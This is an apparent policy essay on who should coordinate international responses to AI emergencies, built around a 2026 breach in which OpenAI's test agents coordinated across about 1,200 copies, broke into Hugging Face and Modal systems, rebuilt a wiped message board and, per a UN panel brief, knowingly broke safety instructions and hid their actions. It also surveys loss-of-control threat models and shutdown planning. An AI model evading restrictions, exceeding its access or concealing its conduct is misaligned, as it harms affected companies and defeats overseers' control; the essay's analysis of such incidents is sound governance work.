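The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief relied on disclosures by two companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Global Issues reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026).

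Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal that conflicted with what they wanted, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. All three conditions were present that summer. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

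The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen, but it said that stopping these agents didn't prove that people could control more capable ones. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. It made no recommendations, but described approaches from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might copy.

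The brief came far too late to serve as a crisis response, appearing 70 days after Hugging Face had locked out the last agents. But the panel could hardly have moved much faster, because it works from published evidence and OpenAI's full report had come out only 26 days before the brief.

Even the independent evidence was narrow in scope. OpenAI had engaged METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. METR said its review would address specific questions rather than fully investigate the causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

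The brief was more useful as preparation for the next incident. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. The brief gave governments that couldn't judge OpenAI's technical report themselves an explanation from experts from every region. The panel also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason to collect reports internationally. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

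In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had chosen the wrong explanation and that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They said the company had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. Dignum had served on the UN AI Advisory Body and so was not opposed to UN work on AI.

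Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel dwelt on the difficulties of making companies pay for harm, such as proving what caused it and deciding what counts as reasonable care. They preferred to treat the breach as corporate misconduct, for which the law already has remedies.

The criticism is partly fair, since calling the agents misaligned can distract from the people who gave them weak restrictions. But the panel did criticise the security failures, and it attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Explaining why agents cheat also helps a regulator decide what a careful company should have done.

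The dispute strengthens one argument for separate bodies. Critics accused the panel of going easy on OpenAI even though the panel had taken no part in the response. If it had spent July working with OpenAI to stop the agents, the accusation would have been much harder to answer.

### Who has the information and the power to act

OpenAI held most of the useful evidence, including the agents' written reasoning and records of their actions. It could also stop the tests, and it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype model that had led the attack. Hugging Face had its own server records and could replace stolen credentials and close the security holes the agents had used. The agents had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used accounts on other services, so no single company could see everything they had done.

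Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting isn't enough to explain why an agent caused harm. Investigators also need records of, for example, the agent's activity, its instructions and the tools it could use. A coordinator could agree with developers in advance on the format of these records, but the records would probably stay with the companies until an incident.

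National authorities can force companies to hand over evidence. According to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the breach by November 2026. Nguyen and colleagues warned that talk of "rogue" agents could hinder such investigations by hiding how the systems work and what managers decided.

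A company has reason to say as little as possible to an investigation that could lead to penalties. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from questions of blame, and an international AI inquiry could do the same. It would also need a right of access to evidence, which the UN's panel lacks.

For now, developers decide much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI keeps a running account of its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, Gibson (2026) reports that the company disclosed six more incidents in September and changed its rules for reporting such behaviour. These disclosures are better than silence, but a company that sets its own reporting rules can also relax them.

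### Reporting deadlines

Governments have begun to require reports. The table shows when a report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due under each rule, if the rule had applied and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State government | 23 July |
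| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 25 July |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. In California, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

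OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, but the rules may not have required it to tell anyone. California requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives its developers to evade safeguards, but only if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The EU's act excludes models that a company uses only for research before release, and the model that led the attack was an internal prototype.

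Even a 72-hour deadline is too slow for coordinating a response. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company had locked them all out by 13 July. If an agent doubled its number of copies every six hours, one copy would become about 4,000 in 72 hours. Reporting rules like this mainly help regulators learn about an incident afterwards, so an emergency system would need a separate duty to call someone immediately, even with incomplete information.

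Reports of near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in late May, an outside expert would have had more than a month to ask why agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages. The expert might have missed the danger, as OpenAI did, but someone who had seen similar reports from other developers would have had a better chance of spotting it.

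Under these rules, no reports go to an international body that could share them worldwide. The EU AI Office comes closest, since it receives reports on behalf of 27 countries. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The UN's panel could learn about trends from these summaries, but they would arrive too late for an emergency response.

Most countries are less prepared than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30 percent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The researchers, from China, Britain and elsewhere, also found clear gaps in emergency response and in cross-border information sharing and exercises. Some countries may be better prepared than they appear, because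 officials may have made arrangements that aren't public.

### Research on preparing for an emergency

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises several studies of AI loss of control that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2025. Somani and colleagues proposed a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasised organisations' readiness and coordination among many parties. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions it would require.

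A third RAND researcher, Vermeer, analysed technical ways to stop an AI system worldwide, including an internet shutdown and high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics. A shutdown could cut hospitals and food suppliers off from systems they depend on, so only governments could reasonably authorise one.

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework sets out what to do when an AI system is out of control and stopping it would be extremely costly. If the system is working against the people trying to stop it, he would escalate in planned steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply.

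Circuit-breakers let governments decide before an emergency when systems should stop automatically, so nobody has to reach a minister for a decision during one. But a false alarm could also stop useful systems, so circuit-breakers suit a testing laboratory better than a national power grid.

The Hugging Face breach also supports Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a system and removing the threat. He separates the two because hidden copies could start again once people relax the restrictions. OpenAI's agents hid no copies of themselves, but they rebuilt their message board after the company wiped it, and keys left behind by one group later helped another. An international coordinator would therefore need scientists even after an attack seemed to be over, to judge when it was safe to reconnect systems.

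Gruetzemacher's framework would have been harder to use at the start of the breach. The agents evaded restrictions, which looks adversarial, but they also coordinated in ways nobody had planned, which he treats as an accident. Responders would have needed experts to tell them which it was, and the framework doesn't cover detection or verification. He developed it by reasoning about possible scenarios and didn't test it in an exercise.

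Mengesha's March 2026 paper addresses the coordination problem more directly by proposing a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans for the same set of emergencies. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had. A public authority would look for conflicts and gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to shut down an agent.

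An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the authority would run the registry and could tie benefits such as government contracts to good plans. Scientists and officials would then have different jobs, even within one institution. The paper argues from experience in fields such as nuclear safety and public health, so it doesn't show that a registry would improve a real response. Companies might also file vague plans to avoid committing themselves. An exercise would quickly expose those plans, but someone would need the authority to demand better ones.

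In the pilot study *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues examined what governments would need to be able to do in an AI emergency. They considered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological attacks and dangerous concentrations of power. For each, they collected scenarios that differed along three dimensions, such as whether someone intended the harm, giving eight combinations. They then judged whether a government ability, such as restricting access to computing power, would apply, could be ready in time and had no substitute. They also rated how well it would work and how much it might harm others.

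The researchers did the ratings themselves. They covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, rated each at most twice, and warn readers not to put much weight on the results. In most cases, they thought a government couldn't use an ability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies, but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI.

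Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each ability had a 90 percent chance of working and failures were independent, the chance that all 12 would work would be about 28 percent (0.9^12). Real failures wouldn't be independent, but the calculation shows how a response can fail even if most of its parts are good.

International joint action ranked near the top under most of the strategies the researchers considered, but restricting the use of AI models came first when they counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. This fits the Hugging Face breach, where a coordinator could have helped people find one another sooner, but someone at OpenAI still had to stop the tests.

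### An agent spreading across computers

The earlier hypothetical emergency involved an AI agent that copies itself between cloud accounts in a dozen countries and breaks into hospital networks. The table shows what scientists would contribute to the response and whose authority each step would need.

| Step | Scientists' task | Authority needed | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Help read unusual alerts | Access to company systems | Cloud companies and hospitals |
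| Verification | Match reports and identify the model | Permission to share logs | National AI institutes |
| Declaration | Estimate the probability and likely spread | Power to declare an emergency | A named international official |
| Containment | Predict how the agent will react | Power to suspend accounts and withdraw the model | Companies and national governments |
| All-clear | Search for remaining copies | Power to end the emergency | The same international official |

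An international body would be most useful in verifying an emergency and preparing to contain it. A cloud company in Singapore and a hospital in Brazil might each have half the evidence about the same AI agent, and neither would have an obvious reason to call the other. The body could compare their reports, ask developers whether they recognised the agent, and pass the evidence to AI institutes.

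The desk could also help companies act together. Suppose they close 95 percent of the agent's accounts, and its copies double every six hours. The remaining 5 percent would return to the original number in about 26 hours. Closing all the accounts at nearly the same time would be much more effective, but someone has to choose the time and make sure each company is ready.

To do this, the desk would need companies to agree beforehand that its request justified suspending an account, and governments to be ready to order suspensions if a company refused. It wouldn't need power over every cloud company. If the developer's own country refused to cooperate, the desk could still help others block the agent, but it might never get the model or the logs it needed to understand the agent.

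### An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure

Now suppose criminals direct AI agents to attack electricity and water companies in four countries.

| Step | Scientists' task | Authority needed | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore services | Help engineers find damaged systems | Control of the networks | Operators and national cyber agencies |
| Compare attacks | Look for shared methods | Permission to exchange secret evidence | National cyber agencies |
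| Cut off the AI | Identify the model and its source | Access to customer records and accounts | Developer |
| Name the attackers | Assess the technical evidence | Police or diplomatic powers | National governments |

Engineers who know the power grid and water systems would matter more than AI specialists in the first few hours. National cyber agencies could lead the response, since they already deal with attacks on these systems and know the companies that run them.

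AI specialists would have a narrower but useful task. If the criminals were using a model through its developer's website, the developer could suspend their accounts and search for related ones. If they had downloaded the model, nobody could switch it off remotely. Hugging Face couldn't tell which kind of access the attacker had during its own incident. An international desk could send a description of the attack to several developers, so that each cyber agency wouldn't have to contact them separately.

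Governments should remain responsible for naming the attackers. The attack might come from a state that belongs to the body coordinating the response. If that body also had to produce an AI risk report that every member trusted, even a correct accusation could damage its scientific work. Its experts could describe the technical evidence without deciding who was guilty.

### An AI-assisted outbreak

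In the last case, hospitals in two countries report an unusual disease. Laboratories find signs that someone made the virus deliberately, and police later learn that a suspect had asked an AI model for help.

| Step | Scientists' task | Authority needed | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the outbreak | Identify the virus and how it spreads | Duty to report cases | National health agencies |
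| Declare an emergency | Estimate the danger | Power to declare | WHO Director-General |
| Treat and protect people | Test treatments and vaccines | Public health powers | Health ministries, with WHO's help |
| Investigate the AI's role | Judge how much the model helped | Power to obtain private records | Police, with AI institutes |
| Prevent another attack | Find the failed safeguard | Power to change or withdraw the model | Developer and its government |

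The WHO should lead the health response without waiting for anyone to establish what the AI did. Investigators might not discover the AI connection for weeks, and an emergency system that required proof of it before acting would lose the time when action helps most.

Once investigators found the connection, AI specialists could help prevent a second attack. They could ask the developer to preserve its records, look for other people making similar requests and check whether competing models had the same weakness. A court or police force would need to authorise searches of private conversations. An international desk could tell other developers what to look for without giving them the suspect's records.

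Governments would want to know whether the AI had given the suspect real help or only repeated information from textbooks, and other scientists would want to check the answer. But publishing the full results could show someone else which requests worked. The emergency staff could share the details with developers and a small group of vetted experts, and the UN's panel could tell all governments which kind of safeguard had failed and how confident the experts were.

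## Would governments give both tasks to one body?

Most governments accept advice more readily than coordination because advice requires much less of them. They can quote the parts of a scientific report they like and ignore the rest, without handing over any server logs. In an AI emergency, an international body coordinating the response would have to ask governments for secret evidence, or ask them to give orders to their own companies.

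Coordination would also demand more of some governments than others. Suppose ten serious AI incidents happen over five years, and eight involve models from American companies. The United States would receive eight requests for company records and have reason to make only two. A country with no AI developers might make several requests and receive none. The United States would therefore gain the least from coordination, even though its help would matter most, unless the incidents were also hurting Americans. The Hugging Face breach did hurt an American company, but American authorities could investigate it without anyone else's help.

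In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), the political scientists Darren Hawkins, David Lake and colleagues describe delegation as a conditional grant of authority. States limit that authority through budgets, appointments and oversight, and can withdraw it. They are less willing to grant it when they want different things from the organisation. Governments that disagree about regulating AI may still all want to know what the latest models can do, so they can share a body that assesses them. They would find it much harder to share an official who can ask for an American or Chinese company's service to be suspended.

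### How emergency powers grow and shrink

Governments sometimes accept strong international powers in a crisis. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied the UN Security Council, the EU and the WHO. He found that such powers sometimes become permanent and sometimes shrink. The outcome depends largely on who argues more convincingly, supporters who say the measures were proportionate to the threat or critics who say they were not.

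The WHO gained power this way during the 2003 SARS outbreak. Its leaders advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, China's Guangdong province and later Toronto, and criticised China for withholding information, although the rules then gave them no clear authority to do so. The outbreak ended within months, and governments wrote similar powers into the 2005 regulations. The 2009 flu pandemic had the opposite effect. After complaints that it had overreacted, the WHO replaced its six-step pandemic scale in 2013 with a looser one that left countries to decide when to act.

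The Security Council moved even faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, it ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. The United States wanted the measure, and other governments had to do much of the work. The Council also kept a list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every country had to freeze the assets of those listed without giving them a hearing. After European judges objected, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests to leave the list.

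An AI emergency office would probably get broad powers only if the United States and China both wanted it to have them during a crisis. If its first emergency declaration looked excessive, governments might cut its authority before it could prove useful. In a combined body, the scientists would depend on those same governments for their next budget.

### The vote on the Panel

The United States opposed the UN's Panel even though the Panel can't declare an emergency or order anyone to do anything. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Paraguay also voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted yes. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote.

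The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate or stifle them, so her objection seems to have been that its advice could lead to UN rules.

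Lovelace also wanted the UN to concentrate on its core missions, such as international peace and security. Supporters of emergency duties could fairly reply that stopping a runaway AI agent fits that mission better than writing about AI and the economy. The Trump administration has shown no sign of accepting this argument.

Governments also limited the Panel by keeping military AI out of its mandate. As Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), the General Assembly deals with military uses in separate resolutions, and a group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons.

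A scientific panel can leave out military systems and still write a useful report. An emergency desk would find it much harder to exclude them, because at first nobody may know whether an AI agent breaking into hospital systems belongs to a criminal, a company or an army. If the desk had to drop the case once evidence pointed to an army, it would be useless in some of the worst crises. But continuing to investigate would mean asking about secret weapons, and governments that accepted the Panel because it stays away from their armed forces would have good reason to object.

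Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN. Oweke describes UN agencies fighting over mandates, and lobbying governments for bigger ones, as they compete for shrinking donations. Governments therefore limited the UN's role to administrative support, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office alone. An emergency budget would give the agencies another thing to compete for.

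The Global Dialogue in July 2026 gave a better idea of what the UN's leaders thought they could get governments to support. Hickok and her co-authors report that Secretary-General Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for building countries' AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. None of these dealt with emergencies.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported signs that UN leaders would push for the next Dialogue, in May 2027, to start considering an AI treaty. A treaty could give an emergency office firmer authority than a General Assembly resolution, but only over the countries that ratified it.

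### The Security Council meeting

AI dominated the opening week of the General Assembly in September 2026. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). On Tuesday, President Trump said the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. On Wednesday, France convened a Security Council meeting where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke.

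The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for several crisis-coordination measures. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman asking for fast incident reports and for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a system for notifying others of incidents "significant to global security". He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A small office could handle the notifications and secure channels without writing any scientific reports.

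Both companies stood to benefit from international standards, which would bind their competitors too. They had also released new models in the week or so since calling for a slower pace, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026). But companies that publicly ask for an incident system will find it harder to refuse to use one.

The governments at the meeting disagreed, the Associated Press reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against forming a clique and forcing other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global safety standards. Jean-Noël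 Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age.

China supports open models, which developers cannot recall once they are released, so an emergency desk would have to rely more on cloud companies and national authorities. China could support international cooperation on AI and still dislike a body that treated open models as a danger.

In a similar Council debate in September 2025, members differed over whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, so it could in principle give an AI body emergency powers. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

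### An American forum and a Chinese organisation

OpenAI has suggested an American-led alternative several times. In May 2026 it backed a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman's July proposal cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models. He wanted "a governance mechanism over the labs" to protect against unsafe racing (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

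On 21 September, OpenAI again called for a US-led coalition, this time to coordinate AI standards. Kratsios rejected new global structures two days later. The US government might be more willing to accept a forum it led, but it hadn't adopted OpenAI's proposal.

The proposal also leaves China's place unclear. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes American state laws as a step towards a national standard and then a "US-led global AI framework". OpenAI also wants the United States to build out a "global democratic AI stack", technology that other countries would use. China is unlikely to join a safety forum that also looks like a plan to sell American technology.

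China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Others, including Iran and Vietnam, signed later that month. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

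WAICO promises members practical help more than protection in an emergency. RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. China also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO could add emergency work later, but a coordinator based in Shanghai would struggle to get logs from American companies.

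The most direct step towards crisis coordination has been between two rivals, the United States and China. Ruberry reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) that the US government was making tentative approaches to China, including about a possible hotline to prevent misunderstandings.

| Arrangement | Members | Scientific assessment | Emergency role |
|---|---|---|---|
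| UN Panel | 40 experts, reporting to all UN members | Yes | None |
| OpenAI's proposed coalition | The United States and others, perhaps China | Standards for measuring AI's abilities | Unclear |
| WAICO | 38 founding countries | Not a listed function | Not a listed function |
| Possible US–China hotline | The United States and China | None | Direct contact |

None of these would be a combined body. The hotline also suggests that states don't always prefer advice to coordination, since the United States voted against the UN's scientific Panel while considering a direct line to its main rival. This is probably because each government could decide what it says on the hotline but can't decide what the Panel writes.

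### The United States and the WHO

The American withdrawal from the WHO shows what can happen when a powerful government turns against a combined body. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of its members and what he considered unfair American payments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Wilkinson and colleagues count it among several American departures that have weakened international institutions.

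The United States gave the WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the organisation's income. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in late 2025 it expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Other countries were reducing aid too, so the American withdrawal wasn't the only cause.

Trump's main complaint was about an emergency, but the money he withdrew had also paid for work on vaccines, tuberculosis and technical guidance. If the WHO's scientists had belonged to a separate organisation, the United States could have left the emergency body and kept paying for the science. This is probably the best political argument for separate bodies. Separation would not have prevented all the damage, though, because the emergency work suffered too.

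Keeping the two tasks in separate bodies might not protect the scientific one, because a government that dislikes its conclusions can leave for that reason alone. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, which has never run an emergency operation.

### Would emergency duties cost the Panel its support?

People who want to keep the Panel purely scientific predict that emergency duties would drive governments away. The Panel's mandate somewhat supports this prediction. Countries accepted a body with no right to company data and no role in military matters, and an emergency office would need at least some of these powers. China, one of the Panel's most important supporters, would be especially reluctant to open its companies' models to outsiders.

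The Panel has more support than it would need to win a budget vote. Under the UN Charter, a budget decision needs a two-thirds majority, with abstentions not counted. If 37 of the countries that voted yes in February voted no on money for an emergency desk, and the rest voted as before, the budget would still pass by 80 votes to 39. One more switch from yes to no would defeat it. But winning the vote might not produce the money, because the United States is the UN's largest contributor and can pay late or not at all.

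The opposite prediction is that major powers will only back a body that helps them in an emergency, and that a scientific panel that writes reports will never matter enough to them. The possible hotline fits this view, as does the IAEA's absence from Trump's list of 66 organisations. But the US government values the IAEA mainly because it inspects other countries' nuclear sites, and the agency's emergency centre probably matters little to that judgement.

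Being useful in a crisis does not guarantee a body the backing of major powers, and it is not always necessary. The United States left the WHO, which does more in health emergencies than any other international body. China voted for an AI panel with no emergency role.

The fear of losing support is better founded, but the risk depends on which duties governments add. A duty to share logs or admit investigators would probably drive away some of the Panel's backers, but a duty to name a contact person who answers at night probably wouldn't, since it reveals nothing. No government has yet had to vote on either. The co-chairs could easily find out where governments stand in the consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue, provided they asked about each duty separately. A single question about "emergency powers" would encourage governments to imagine the most intrusive version and refuse.

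### All countries or a few

Guterres prefers a universal approach. He said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This seems right for scientific assessment, which gains authority from wide membership.

The governments that matter most in an emergency are those with leading AI developers, large data centres or control over important parts of the chip supply, perhaps 15 in all. They could hold exercises together and share secrets they would never give to the whole UN. Wilkinson and her co-authors also warn that the UN's search for consensus can reduce AI agreements to whatever the least willing country will accept.

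A small group would still need both the United States and China, so Chesterman and Hall's plan to start without them wouldn't suit an emergency office. Without China, the group would resemble the clique that Fu Cong complained about, and it couldn't reach an agent running on Chinese servers. The United States already leads "Pax Silica", a group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains, and China has WAICO. If each group built its own emergency office, staff in both might spend the first hours of a crisis wondering whether the other side had caused it, so a hotline between the offices would be more useful than either group's founding agreement.

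The G20 may be the best compromise, because it includes both powers and has already created the Financial Stability Board. Britain leads it in 2027, and Miliband said controlling AI would be central to its discussions. He was talking about standards, but governments could use the same meetings to agree on contacts and exercises.

Countries outside a small group would have reason to worry, because a hospital in Kenya could be among an agent's first victims while Kenya's government had no seat in the group and no right to a warning. The group could accept a duty to alert any country under attack, even if it kept the technical details to itself. Poorer countries might accept that bargain more readily if they also had an equal place in the scientific body.

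### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's researchers think a crisis may finally make agreement possible. Wilkinson and her co-authors argue that a sudden, visible disaster can make the consequences of inaction worse, speed up decisions and weaken the vetoes that block agreement in normal times. The opportunity soon passes as attention moves on. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states are wary of strict regulation because it might drive innovation elsewhere, so governments must either change those incentives or wait for a crisis that makes the need for coordination obvious.

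The two conventions that followed Chernobyl show that a disaster can lead governments to cooperate, but they required little of governments, and both sides in the Cold War had reactors and feared another accident. After COVID-19, which was far more destructive, governments strengthened the International Health Regulations and adopted a new pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States blamed both China and the WHO and withdrew from the WHO. If an AI disaster began with a Chinese model and hurt Americans, or the reverse, it could easily worsen relations between the two governments.

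The Hugging Face breach was a small test of the theory. Within about ten weeks, 22 countries had signed a declaration and two leading companies had asked the Security Council for incident reporting, but the United States still rejected international controls. A breach that killed nobody was unlikely to change that, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would react to a catastrophe.

Chatham House also finds that crises tend to speed up the use of existing mechanisms and seldom produce new ones. This is awkward for anyone who favours separate bodies, because a crisis could lead to a combined body without anyone having decided that it was a good idea. If a disaster struck next year, governments would look for an international institution that already had AI experts, and the UN's Panel would be an obvious choice. They might give it emergency duties within days, with no extra staff and no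 rules to protect its scientists.

Governments could avoid this by naming an emergency lead now, even one with a tiny budget. After a disaster, they could then expand it instead of the advisory body.

### What the next Secretary-General could change

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, after ten years. Hickok and her co-authors call the choice of his successor critical for AI governance, and expect the new Secretary-General to build on the Panel's first report and the July initiatives. The next Secretary-General can't give the Panel new duties or force companies to hand over logs, but could do several useful things without asking the General Assembly for new powers.

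The Charter already lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to international peace and security to the Security Council's attention. Guterres used that power over Gaza in December 2023. A successor could announce in advance what kind of AI incident would justify using it and which experts they would consult first. This would create a basic international alert system, although the Council could ignore an alert and the Secretary-General would have no right to see the evidence.

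The next Secretary-General could also ask the UN's digital technology office to keep a list of emergency contacts at AI companies and national institutes and test it twice a year. A few existing staff could do this, but they would need to be separate from the people who help the Panel write its reports. Otherwise, the UN would start combining the two tasks inside its own secretariat.

How far any Secretary-General goes in raising the alarm will depend partly on the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can block a candidate for a first or second term. Someone who hopes to serve again in 2032 has a reason not to raise the alarm about an American or Chinese company. A Secretary-General who ruled out a second term at the start would be freer to do so.
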